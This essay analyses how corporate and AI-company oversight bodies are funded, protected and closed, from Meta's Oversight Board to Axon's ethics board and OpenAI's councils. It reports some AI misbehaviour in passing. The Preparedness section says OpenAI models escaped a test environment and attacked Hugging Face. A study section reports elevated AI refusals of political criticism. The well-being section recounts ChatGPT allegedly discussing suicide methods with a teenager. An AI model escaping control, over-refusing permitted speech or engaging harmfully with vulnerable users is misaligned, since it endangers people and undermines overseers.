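Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* recalls that Zuckerberg once justified the Board by saying that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions" alone. The Board used its only route, questioning Meta about the new rules in cases already before it. In April 2025 it published the results, complaining that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* reported. It also urged Meta to examine the possible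 harm. Meta did not bring back fact-checking in the United States.

Later in 2025 Meta did ask the Board for advice on Community Notes, the system of user-written notes that had replaced fact-checkers in the United States. But it asked what to consider when introducing the notes in other countries, so the Board was advising on how to extend a decision Meta had already made. Meta can also withdraw a request, as it did in May 2022 after asking for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The Board called the withdrawal "disappointing".

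The charter lets Meta ask the Board for advice on policy but never requires it to. The Board therefore scores 0 for decision rights before a major change and 1 afterwards, when it can attach recommendations to a case. A fair defence of this design is that the Board was never meant to control Meta's strategy, and that an unelected panel perhaps shouldn't. But a forecaster who had looked only at the Board's excellent record on single posts would have badly overestimated its influence in January 2025.

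### Whether the Board was worth creating

Recent events have strengthened Douek's basic objection that the Board depends on Meta's consent. Meta has lost some interest in the Board, even though the Board did nothing to forfeit Meta's support and its formal powers are intact. Nick Clegg, the executive who championed the Board most strongly, left Meta in 2025.

Defenders reply that no other outsiders have this kind of access. The best example is cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed them, so rule-breaking posts sometimes stayed up for weeks. After a whistleblower revealed the programme in 2021, the Board got Meta to explain how it worked and made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that, for 90 percent of the reviews in the first half of 2023, decisions took 96 percent less time than in the previous half-year.

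It is harder to say what Meta would have done without the Board. The whistleblower's revelations had put Meta under pressure to repair cross-check anyway. The Board also takes credit for Meta's labels on AI-generated images and video, but other large platforms introduced similar labels around the same time without such a board. The Board's influence is probably clearest on obscure matters where nobody else was pressing Meta to change, such as telling users which rule they had broken.

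The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It also hoped that other platforms would copy the model or join it, but none has. The Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* repeats the invitation.

Most of that effort now goes into AI. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that AI companies need overseers who publish their decisions and the companies' responses. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Board, drew similar lessons in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). In July 2026 the Board published a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for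 countries with stronger protections. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) described the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. In October the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

The members have an obvious interest in finding new work, but their argument could still be right. The larger obstacle is that working for another company would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta has to agree to them. By April 2026 some AI companies had privately shown interest, but Meta had not said whether it would agree. Meta had long encouraged the Board to look for other sources of money, and it had readily approved the changes that allowed the trust to fund the European appeals centre. But Meta competes with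 AI companies, and Board members have spent years learning confidential details of Meta's systems.

Meta's power to veto a second funder is the worst feature of the Board's dependence on it, because a body with a single funder can normally reduce the risk by finding another. The Board can evidently publish studies and open letters without Meta's permission, but that work doesn't bring in money to pay the staff. One option in the talks that Platformer described was for the trust to create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms without Meta.

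### One funder or several

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism offers a comparison, because several companies pay for it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 because terrorist material that one platform removed quickly turned up on another. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images and videos. Members can compare new uploads with the database without exchanging the material itself.

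On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, but others kept appearing across the internet. New Zealand and France then led the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies committed to stop such material from spreading. That September the companies in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism announced that they would turn it from a loose partnership into an independent organisation with its own staff. Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, became its first executive director in 2020. The companies also agreed on a protocol for quickly sharing hashes (digital fingerprints of files) during an attack.

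Although the forum is called "independent", its founding companies kept their seats on its governing board. A separate committee of officials, academics and campaigners can only advise. The forum cannot order a member to remove anything, because each company applies its own rules to a match. On the authority rating, it gets a 0 for decisions about content and a 1 each for budget and continuity, since the companies that pay for it also govern it. Although the Oversight Board has one funder and the forum has several, the Board is much freer to contradict the company that funds it.

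Having several funders makes cuts more frequent but a sudden loss of all funding much less likely. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. A body with one funder then has a 10 percent chance of losing all its money that year. With four equal funders, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 0.01 percent, but the chance of losing at least one is 34 percent. The chance of losing all four is higher if the funders act together, as technology companies often do when they cut costs or the political mood changes.

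The forum also gives its funders access to hashes that they use every day. A company that left would risk losing that access and having to collect the hashes itself. The Oversight Board gives Meta public credibility and some good advice, but how much Meta needs the credibility depends on how much criticism it faces. Funders have a stronger reason to keep supporting a service they use, though such a service is a weak check on them if it never contradicts them.

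Appeals Centre Europe has a third funding arrangement. The Board's trust paid to start it, but its income now comes mainly from fees that platforms owe for each case under the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform that dislikes the centre's decisions can't legally stop paying, though it can still ignore the decisions.

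## Finding out who can close the body

A founder can close a safety body by letting its money run out, as Meta may yet do with the Oversight Board. Most founders can act faster by announcing the body's closure. The five founders in the table below apparently needed nobody else's consent to do so.

| Body | Background | What the founder promised | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
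| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Staff protests in 2018 over military uses of AI | Four meetings in 2019 and a published report | Google closed it on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it | A promise to find other ways of getting outside opinions |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel | The company's use of hospital patients' data | Broad access, money for outside research and a yearly report | In November 2018 DeepMind said it would scrap the panel in its existing form | Talk of a restructured panel, which came to nothing |
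| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Scrutiny of hate speech and child exploitation on social networks | A role advising on rules and products | Twitter dissolved it by email on 12 December 2022 | Meetings with single organisations or small groups |
| Twitch's Safety Advisory Council | Harassment on the platform | Paid work advising on policies and products | Twitch ended the members' contracts on 31 May 2024 | A council drawn mainly from Twitch's own ambassadors |
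| OpenAI's mission alignment team | No stated crisis, but it began on the day the chief technology officer resigned | To promote the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | A new post for its leader, who had left by August |

These bodies lasted between nine days and more than six years. They are in the table because they ended, so forecasters can't use them, as they can the counts of federal agencies, to estimate how often such bodies close, but they are more useful for working out why. Several had more than one thing go wrong at once, and the best way to identify the main cause is to ask which single change, if it had not happened, would most likely have left the body in place.

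### A dispute over members

Google adopted AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In March 2019 it announced an outside council to advise on hard cases under those principles. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, said they would discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and promised a report on their discussions.

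One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees published an open letter demanding her removal because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) also mentions controversy over a second member. Google then closed the whole council, apparently before it had met.

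The employees had asked Google to remove one person. But the announcement contained no procedure for removing or replacing a member, so Google had to either overrule its staff or dismiss a prominent conservative. Closing the council let it avoid both. If the council had been able to judge complaints about its own members, Google could have referred this one to it. The council had also not yet produced any work, so its defenders had little to cite.

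The promise of a one-year term gave the council no protection, because Google had kept the right to end it early. The council had not yet criticised anything, so this was not a case of a company silencing its critics.

### Reorganisation

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016 to work with British hospitals. The unit's review panel had unusually generous terms. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that its nine members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire outside experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense. The only condition was that they publish a report every year.

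Sources disagree about whether the panel was created in response to a crisis. Research Professional News describes it as a response to concerns about patient data in DeepMind's project with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. DeepMind and the panel itself both say it was set up when the unit launched, before the press revealed the extent of the data sharing that spring. If those dates are right, the panel began as a precaution and the scandal came soon after. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

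In June 2018 the panel set out 12 principles and planned to assess DeepMind against them every year. *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) praised the panel's "robust challenges". Five months later the company announced that the team behind Streams, its app for doctors and nurses, would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to reach many more patients. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

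That reason is plausible, but a company that valued the panel could have added members from other countries. Google discussed a restructured version. By April 2019 it was disbanding the panel instead, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The complaint about access is hard to reconcile with the panel's published account. Perhaps access got worse, or members were franker in private.

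The regulator's demands outlasted the panel. The regulator told Silicon UK that it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place after the work moved to Google. DeepMind's promise to the panel was voluntary and did not bind the parent company that took over the work. A forecaster should therefore check whether the founding document binds successors. If it binds only a subsidiary or a named department, the founder can end the body by reorganising, without deciding against oversight itself.

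An internal team is even easier to reorganise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the leader of its new mission alignment team on 25 September 2024. The team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so it was a safety body only in a loose sense. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved its seven employees to other teams, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam had left by August 2026, about half a year after taking that title, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

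### A new owner

Twitter formed its council in 2016, as criticism of social networks for spreading hate and terrorist material grew, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Joe.My.God. (2022). Its members, about 100 civil rights and other organisations, were volunteers who only gave advice. Former members pointed out in the *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022) that they had made no decisions about particular posts or accounts and had no say in what Twitter invested in. They were rebutting what they called disinformation from Twitter's new leadership.

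Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. According to WHYY's *Musk’s Twitter disbands its Trust and Safety advisory group*, the council was due to meet Twitter's representatives on 12 December, but shortly before the meeting Twitter emailed members to tell them the council no longer existed. Rappler reports that Twitter explained in the email that the council was "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views. Twitter also took down the council's web page.

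The change of owner looks like a better explanation for the council's closure than cost-cutting, because the people who had invited these organisations and knew why were mostly gone within weeks. *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council* (Dang, 2022) reported that the company had laid off about half its workforce, around 3,700 people, and that more than 1,000 others had resigned, including the former head of trust and safety. Musk was cutting costs severely at the time, but closing a council of volunteers would save little beyond the time of the staff who dealt with it.

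Twitter promised to replace the council with "bilateral or small group meetings" and "regional contacts", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ deeply concerned by dissolution of Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). Even if Twitter kept that promise, organisations it met one at a time would find it much harder to compare what they had been told and object jointly than a hundred organisations meeting together would.

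### Cost cutting

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, created its council in 2020. Its nine members included streamers, moderators and experts on online harassment, and they advised on matters such as nudity rules and "hate raids", in which groups of users flood a streamer's chat with abuse. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC New York, Twitch called the members into a meeting on 6 May 2024 and told them that their contracts would end on 31 May and that they would not be paid for the second half of the year.

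The email relied on a clause in the members' contracts, which PC Gamer's *Twitch is replacing members on its Safety Advisory Council for Twitch Ambassadors* quotes. A contract that the company can end on 25 days' notice protects the members' pay only for that period, though it can make the body look solid from outside.

Twitch saved at most $90,000 by skipping the council's second payment. Tubefilter (2024) gives the members' pay as $10,000 to $20,000 a year, so the whole council cost between $90,000 and $180,000 a year. Twitch had laid off more than 500 employees that year, which must have saved hundreds of times as much. But a low cost doesn't protect a safety body if nobody inside the company will argue for keeping it. According to the CNBC report quoted by Nieman Lab, the decision came during more than a year of cuts across the industry that fell heavily on safety and ethics teams.

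Twitch said the council would continue and draw on about 180 people in its ambassador programme, according to PhoneArena's *Twitch cuts its entire Safety Advisory Council*. The new council may give useful advice, because streamers know things about harassment that professors don't. But Twitch chooses its ambassadors, and many streamers depend on the platform for income or an audience. Anyone who tracked the council by name would record that it survived, although Twitch had replaced all the outside experts at once. That counts as replacement on the continuity scale, so the council gets a 0.

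### Failure of the company

A body can also close without anyone deciding to close it. Character.AI lets people talk with invented AI characters. In October 2025, while families were suing it over harm to minors, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. K-12 Dive reported that the company also promised to launch and fund an independent nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* adds that the company planned to invite academics, policymakers and other technology firms to take part, but did not disclose how much it would pay. Fortune (2026) reported a settlement with families in January.

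Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

It is unclear whether the lab ever opened. Its prospects depend mostly on whether Character.AI had already transferred the money. If the lab was a separate legal entity with cash in its own account, it could outlive the company. If it had only a promise of future funding, it would at best be one of the company's creditors, and a buyer in this kind of sale can usually take a bankrupt company's assets without most of its debts. The new owner would also have no obligation to keep a safety lab.

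This makes the founder's finances part of the check. A young company facing lawsuits is more likely than most both to announce a safety body and to run out of money. Because the lab's founder was such a company, it would have been worth asking in November 2025 whether the lab was registered, whether it had directors, and how much money it had in the bank.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

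OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. That was weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

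An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI and the Financial Times both describe an arrangement in which senior people in existing teams are responsible for separate risks, but they disagree about whether this is still a team. OpenAI's description is fair if Jain's leaders share staff and produce one assessment of each model, but the Financial Times is closer to the truth if they share only a manager.

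OpenAI could make the change without anyone's permission, so the team's continuity rating is 0 whether or not it still exists. TNW links the change to a wider effort to simplify the company before it goes public. It also counts Preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, though this assumes the Financial Times is right.

### Moving the work into product teams

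Founders often answer criticism of a closure by saying the work goes on elsewhere. There is a decent case for this. A central safety team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its members may know less about a product than the engineers who build it. A specialist who sits with those engineers can object while a change is still easy to make. TNW notes that many security organisations have spread their specialists out for this reason.

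In early August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold that OpenAI itself calls critical. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since somebody at the company could still recognise a serious risk and act on it. However, OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and only a few days after the breakup, staff may still have been following the old team's habits.

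The case is much weaker for outside councils. A product team can take over a council's research or rule drafting, but it can't provide an outside view because its members work for the company. When DeepMind's panel ended, no engineer at Google could replace reviewers who hadn't signed non-disclosure agreements. A founder that closes an outside council and points to its own product teams doesn't answer critics who object to the loss of outside review.

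The claim can be checked for internal work. A founder that has moved the work should be able to name the person now responsible for each part. That person should have time set aside for the job and a way to take a warning past the manager who wants to launch the product. The founder should still produce whatever the old body did, such as a yearly report or a risk assessment for each model, and the new versions should be about as candid. The most convincing evidence would be a launch that the relocated staff delayed or changed at some cost to the company.

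Counting warnings alone would not be enough. Suppose a central team raised 20 concerns a year, 5 of which changed a product, and that a year after the move its former members still raise 20, but only 1 changes anything. The work has moved, as the founder said it would, but it has lost most of its influence. The FDA's safety staff, who worked alongside the people approving drugs, were in roughly that position before 2006.

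Outsiders will rarely see such figures, but former members of Twitter's council can provide part of the evidence. They are free to talk, and they know whether anyone ever invited them to the promised small meetings.

### How Anthropic's trust is protected

Unlike the bodies above, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over its own closure. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, did not create the trust after a crisis. It wrote in 2023 that it had been developing the trust since the company began, and described it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company.

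The trust holds a single special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can affect a product only through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Managers therefore can't disband the trust the way Twitch disbanded its council.

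The rules for changing the trust are less reassuring. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders could amend it together. The trustees and the directors could also do so, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' agreement, though the required supermajority would grow over time. The designers called this last route a failsafe. Trustees who pick their own successors answer to nobody, so investors might reasonably want a remedy if the trustees started to act recklessly.

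AI Lab Watch objected that the failsafe could leave the trust powerless, since Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The numbers needed to judge this were not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (by the pseudonymous writer loops, October 2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

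The company's sale of shares to the public that November changed who could threaten the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold one share that gives them 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. Employees get a separate class of shares that vote only on a limited set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

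Whether this is an improvement depends on whom the trust is supposed to restrain. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that treated the investors' power to end the trust as the trust's main weakness. People who buy shares on the stock exchange now hold at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they can't force a change alone. This protects well against pressure for profit but poorly against a bad decision by the founders, who share the power to make such a change.

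For continuity, the trust gets a 2 at its founding, because closing it over the trustees' opposition required the agreement of outside investors whom the company couldn't dismiss. Its latest rating is 1. Anthropic can dismiss any particular employee but hardly all of them, so the new rule falls between 1 and 2, and the lower rating applies. For decisions about products, the trust gets a 0.

Even a well-protected body can lose power by not using it. In early October 2026, loops counted seven seats on Anthropic's board, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the four had been empty since May, so the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive normally has the deciding vote when the board splits evenly. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

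## Watching the first disagreement: Axon's ethics board and OpenAI's well-being council

Outsiders can't tell from a record of constant agreement whether a safety body has a lot of influence over its founder or none. If the body approves twenty plans in a row, the founder may have changed each plan beforehand to win approval, or may have written them all without considering the body. Outsiders learn much more when the body opposes something the founder wants, because the founder then has to choose between the plan and the advice.

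Five questions are worth asking at that point.

1. Did the founder consult the body before deciding? Changing a draft is easy, but a founder that has already announced a plan has to back down in public.
2. Did the body's view become public? If it didn't, the founder pays almost nothing for ignoring it.
3. Did the founder answer the objection? Repeating the case for the plan doesn't count.
4. Did the plan change, and did the change last?
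5. Did the members stay? Departures show how seriously members took the dispute, but they also let the founder choose new members.

Axon, which makes police equipment, and OpenAI each had an advisory body that came to disagree seriously with the company. Both bodies score 0 on all three scales at their founding, because their members could only advise, neither body is known to have had its own money, and the companies could replace the members at will. Neither body had the formal power to delay a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

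### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon sells Taser stun guns and body cameras, and says more than 95 percent of US state and local police agencies use its technology. It announced its AI Ethics Board in April 2018, while exploring real-time face recognition for its cameras. The announcement caused controversy, according to WYSU's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). No single scandal had forced Axon to act, so the board was only loosely a reactive safety body.

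The members of Axon's AI Ethics Board were outside experts in fields such as computer science, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties, according to one of the board's reports. Police Magazine reported that Axon had promised to publish one or two such reports a year.

The board's early record was good. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts that the board worried Axon could not introduce face recognition responsibly, and that Axon banned the technology from its body cameras. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

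Face recognition was arguably the board's first disagreement with Axon, and the board won it. But Axon was only exploring the idea and gave up little by dropping it. A forecaster who judged the board by that win alone would have been too optimistic, so it matters how much the founder wants what the body opposes. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted armed drones very much. In a 2019 book, he imagined a drone with a Taser stopping a shooting at a daycare centre.

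### The Taser drone

The board spent more than a year considering such a drone. Axon proposed a narrow pilot study in which police would use it only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the study. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible study would need, and they started work on a public report.

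On 2 June 2022, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a very different plan, under which Axon would install Taser drones in schools and other public places and AI-powered surveillance would activate them. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

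Smith denied exploiting the tragedy and said the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). That is a reason to publish the idea, but it doesn't explain why Axon couldn't have asked its board first.

On 6 June nine of the 12 members announced their resignations, and Axon halted the project. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it. That person must have objected more to the move into schools, or to Axon bypassing the board, than to armed drones as such. The nine wrote in their statement that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before.

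The pause did not last. In April 2023 Axon's leadership wrote that it saw longer-term opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in the company's research pipeline, though Axon had nothing for sale. The spokesperson added that interest was highest in "areas of public safety", which suggests that Axon had at least become less keen on schools.

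Axon eventually gave a longer answer, but to its shareholders. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolent alternatives to conflict, had proposed that shareholders vote to end the drone project. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings. When The Markup asked, Axon did not share the analysis behind that figure, so outsiders could not check it.

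### Axon's next council

Three months after the resignations, Axon (2022) announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders and academics. Axon calls the council independent, but Regina Holloway, an Axon vice president, leads it. Holloway knows the field from her work at the Policing Project, the New York University centre that Friedman founded. Still, an employee is in a much weaker position than an outside professor to tell the chief executive that a favourite project is a mistake.

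The new council also sees less of Axon's work, evaluating a limited number of early-stage products a year and "not Axon's complete product line", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website and no copy of its operating principles. Axon would not say whether the council was advising on the drone. The company has since offered a year-end report for 2023 and written about the council's first meeting of 2024, which seems to be the council's last publicly dated activity. Axon's undated staff page, *Meet the team*, lists managing the council among Holloway's duties.

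The council therefore still scores 0 on all three scales. Axon replaced a board that had publicly opposed it with one it runs more closely, and no outsider could penalise it for doing so.

### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI formed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI after a backlash over the first known suicide of a minor linked to ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*.

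The council's founding document is a blog post, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council had eight members, mostly researchers on mental health, child development and technology. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It now promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. But it also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and it did not commit to publishing the council's advice or responding to it.

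OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. His post came hours after the council's announcement and surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. It is not publicly known whether Altman had told the council. Its members had met OpenAI's teams the week before, but the company's account of that meeting doesn't mention erotica.

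Altman answered critics by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. This is a serious argument. Psychologists have no special authority on how much freedom adults should have, but they know more than most people about the risks for vulnerable users, which OpenAI had recruited them to advise on.

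In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress. The members were "unanimous—and furious", according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite the members' concerns.

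Figures support the warning about minors. OpenAI planned to keep them out of the erotic chats with software that estimates a user's age. At one point this software classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access.

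OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. It could have reduced the error by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would have shut out more adults. At that scale, a 2 percent error rate would still let in 2 million teenagers.

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, but insisted that the feature was still coming. On 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

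Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan was still on hold in September, with no launch date and no formal cancellation.

### Whether the council caused the reversal

The council opposed the plan in January, and OpenAI shelved it in March. The reason OpenAI gave is slight evidence that the council influenced the decision, since emotional attachment was one of the council's two main worries. But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

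One was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to The Next Web, this may have been the decisive objection. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that employees doubted the product fitted the company's mission and that one senior employee left over it. OpenAI was also dropping what its executives called "side quests", and it closed its video app Sora in the same week. This suggests it might have cut the erotic chats even if nobody had thought them dangerous.

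Legal pressure on OpenAI had also grown. By March it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them in an investor document among the top risks to its business. The Federal Trade Commission was asking OpenAI and other companies how chatbots could harm children and teenagers.

OpenAI would probably have shelved the plan even without the council, because its models produced illegal material, its investors were unhappy and it had a new strategy. The council's objection alone would probably not have been enough, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept working on the feature. AFP's summary of the Financial Times report mentions pushback from staff and investors but not from the council.

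The council could still have contributed in ways that are hard to see from outside. Its arguments may have helped employees who were already worried, and its warning may have made a launch legally riskier. If a teenager had died after using the erotic chats, a lawyer for the family could have pointed out that all of OpenAI's own experts had advised against them.

Publicity probably came too late to explain the first step back, the delay in early March, because the Wall Street Journal's report on the council described that delay as having already happened. At most, the report influenced the decision to shelve the plan later that month.

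The council probably made the reversal slightly more likely or slightly quicker. The council's rating for decision rights is still 0, because OpenAI never had to answer it and never publicly did so in any detail. If OpenAI revives the plan, outsiders will have a better test, because they can ask whether it consulted the council before announcing anything.

### What happened to OpenAI's council afterwards

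No member is known to have resigned in protest, and OpenAI kept working with the council. In February 2026, a month after the clash, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) cited the council's help with a planned feature that lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to alert if the adult seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When the feature came out in May, OpenAI quoted a council member, Munmun De Choudhury, supporting it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

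Later signs are weaker. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced the August launch of a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, refers to "expert input" but does not mention the council. Another council member, Mathilde Cerioli, spoke at an OpenAI event about teenagers on 5 October (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*). Her talk shows that at least one member was still willing to appear with the company, but not that the council was still meeting.

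OpenAI's page about the council now lists only six members and gives no reason for the change. Andrew Przybylski, a researcher at Oxford, is no longer listed. He may not have resigned, since an undated Oxford Internet Institute page, *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age*, still describes him as a current member.

So the council seems to have had some influence on features that OpenAI already wanted to build. That influence may well help people in distress, and the members could not have had it if they had left in January. But OpenAI also benefited because they stayed. It could quote one of them in a product announcement four months after it had overridden them all.

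### What members gain and lose by leaving

Resignation can work quickly. Axon's members had failed to stop Smith in private, but the company halted the project within days of the announcement. Other people had also criticised the plan, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. They were still unusually hard to dismiss, because nine respected experts left together within a week and gave a reason any reader could understand. One member leaving quietly a year later would have done Axon little harm.

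Members can threaten to resign many times, but once they resign they can no longer use the threat. The nine who left Axon's board had no seats left to give up when the company returned to armed drones in 2023. They had also lost what they called an "unparalleled view" of the products that police suppliers were considering. Axon was then free to design a council more to its liking. Google closed its whole council during a dispute over its members.

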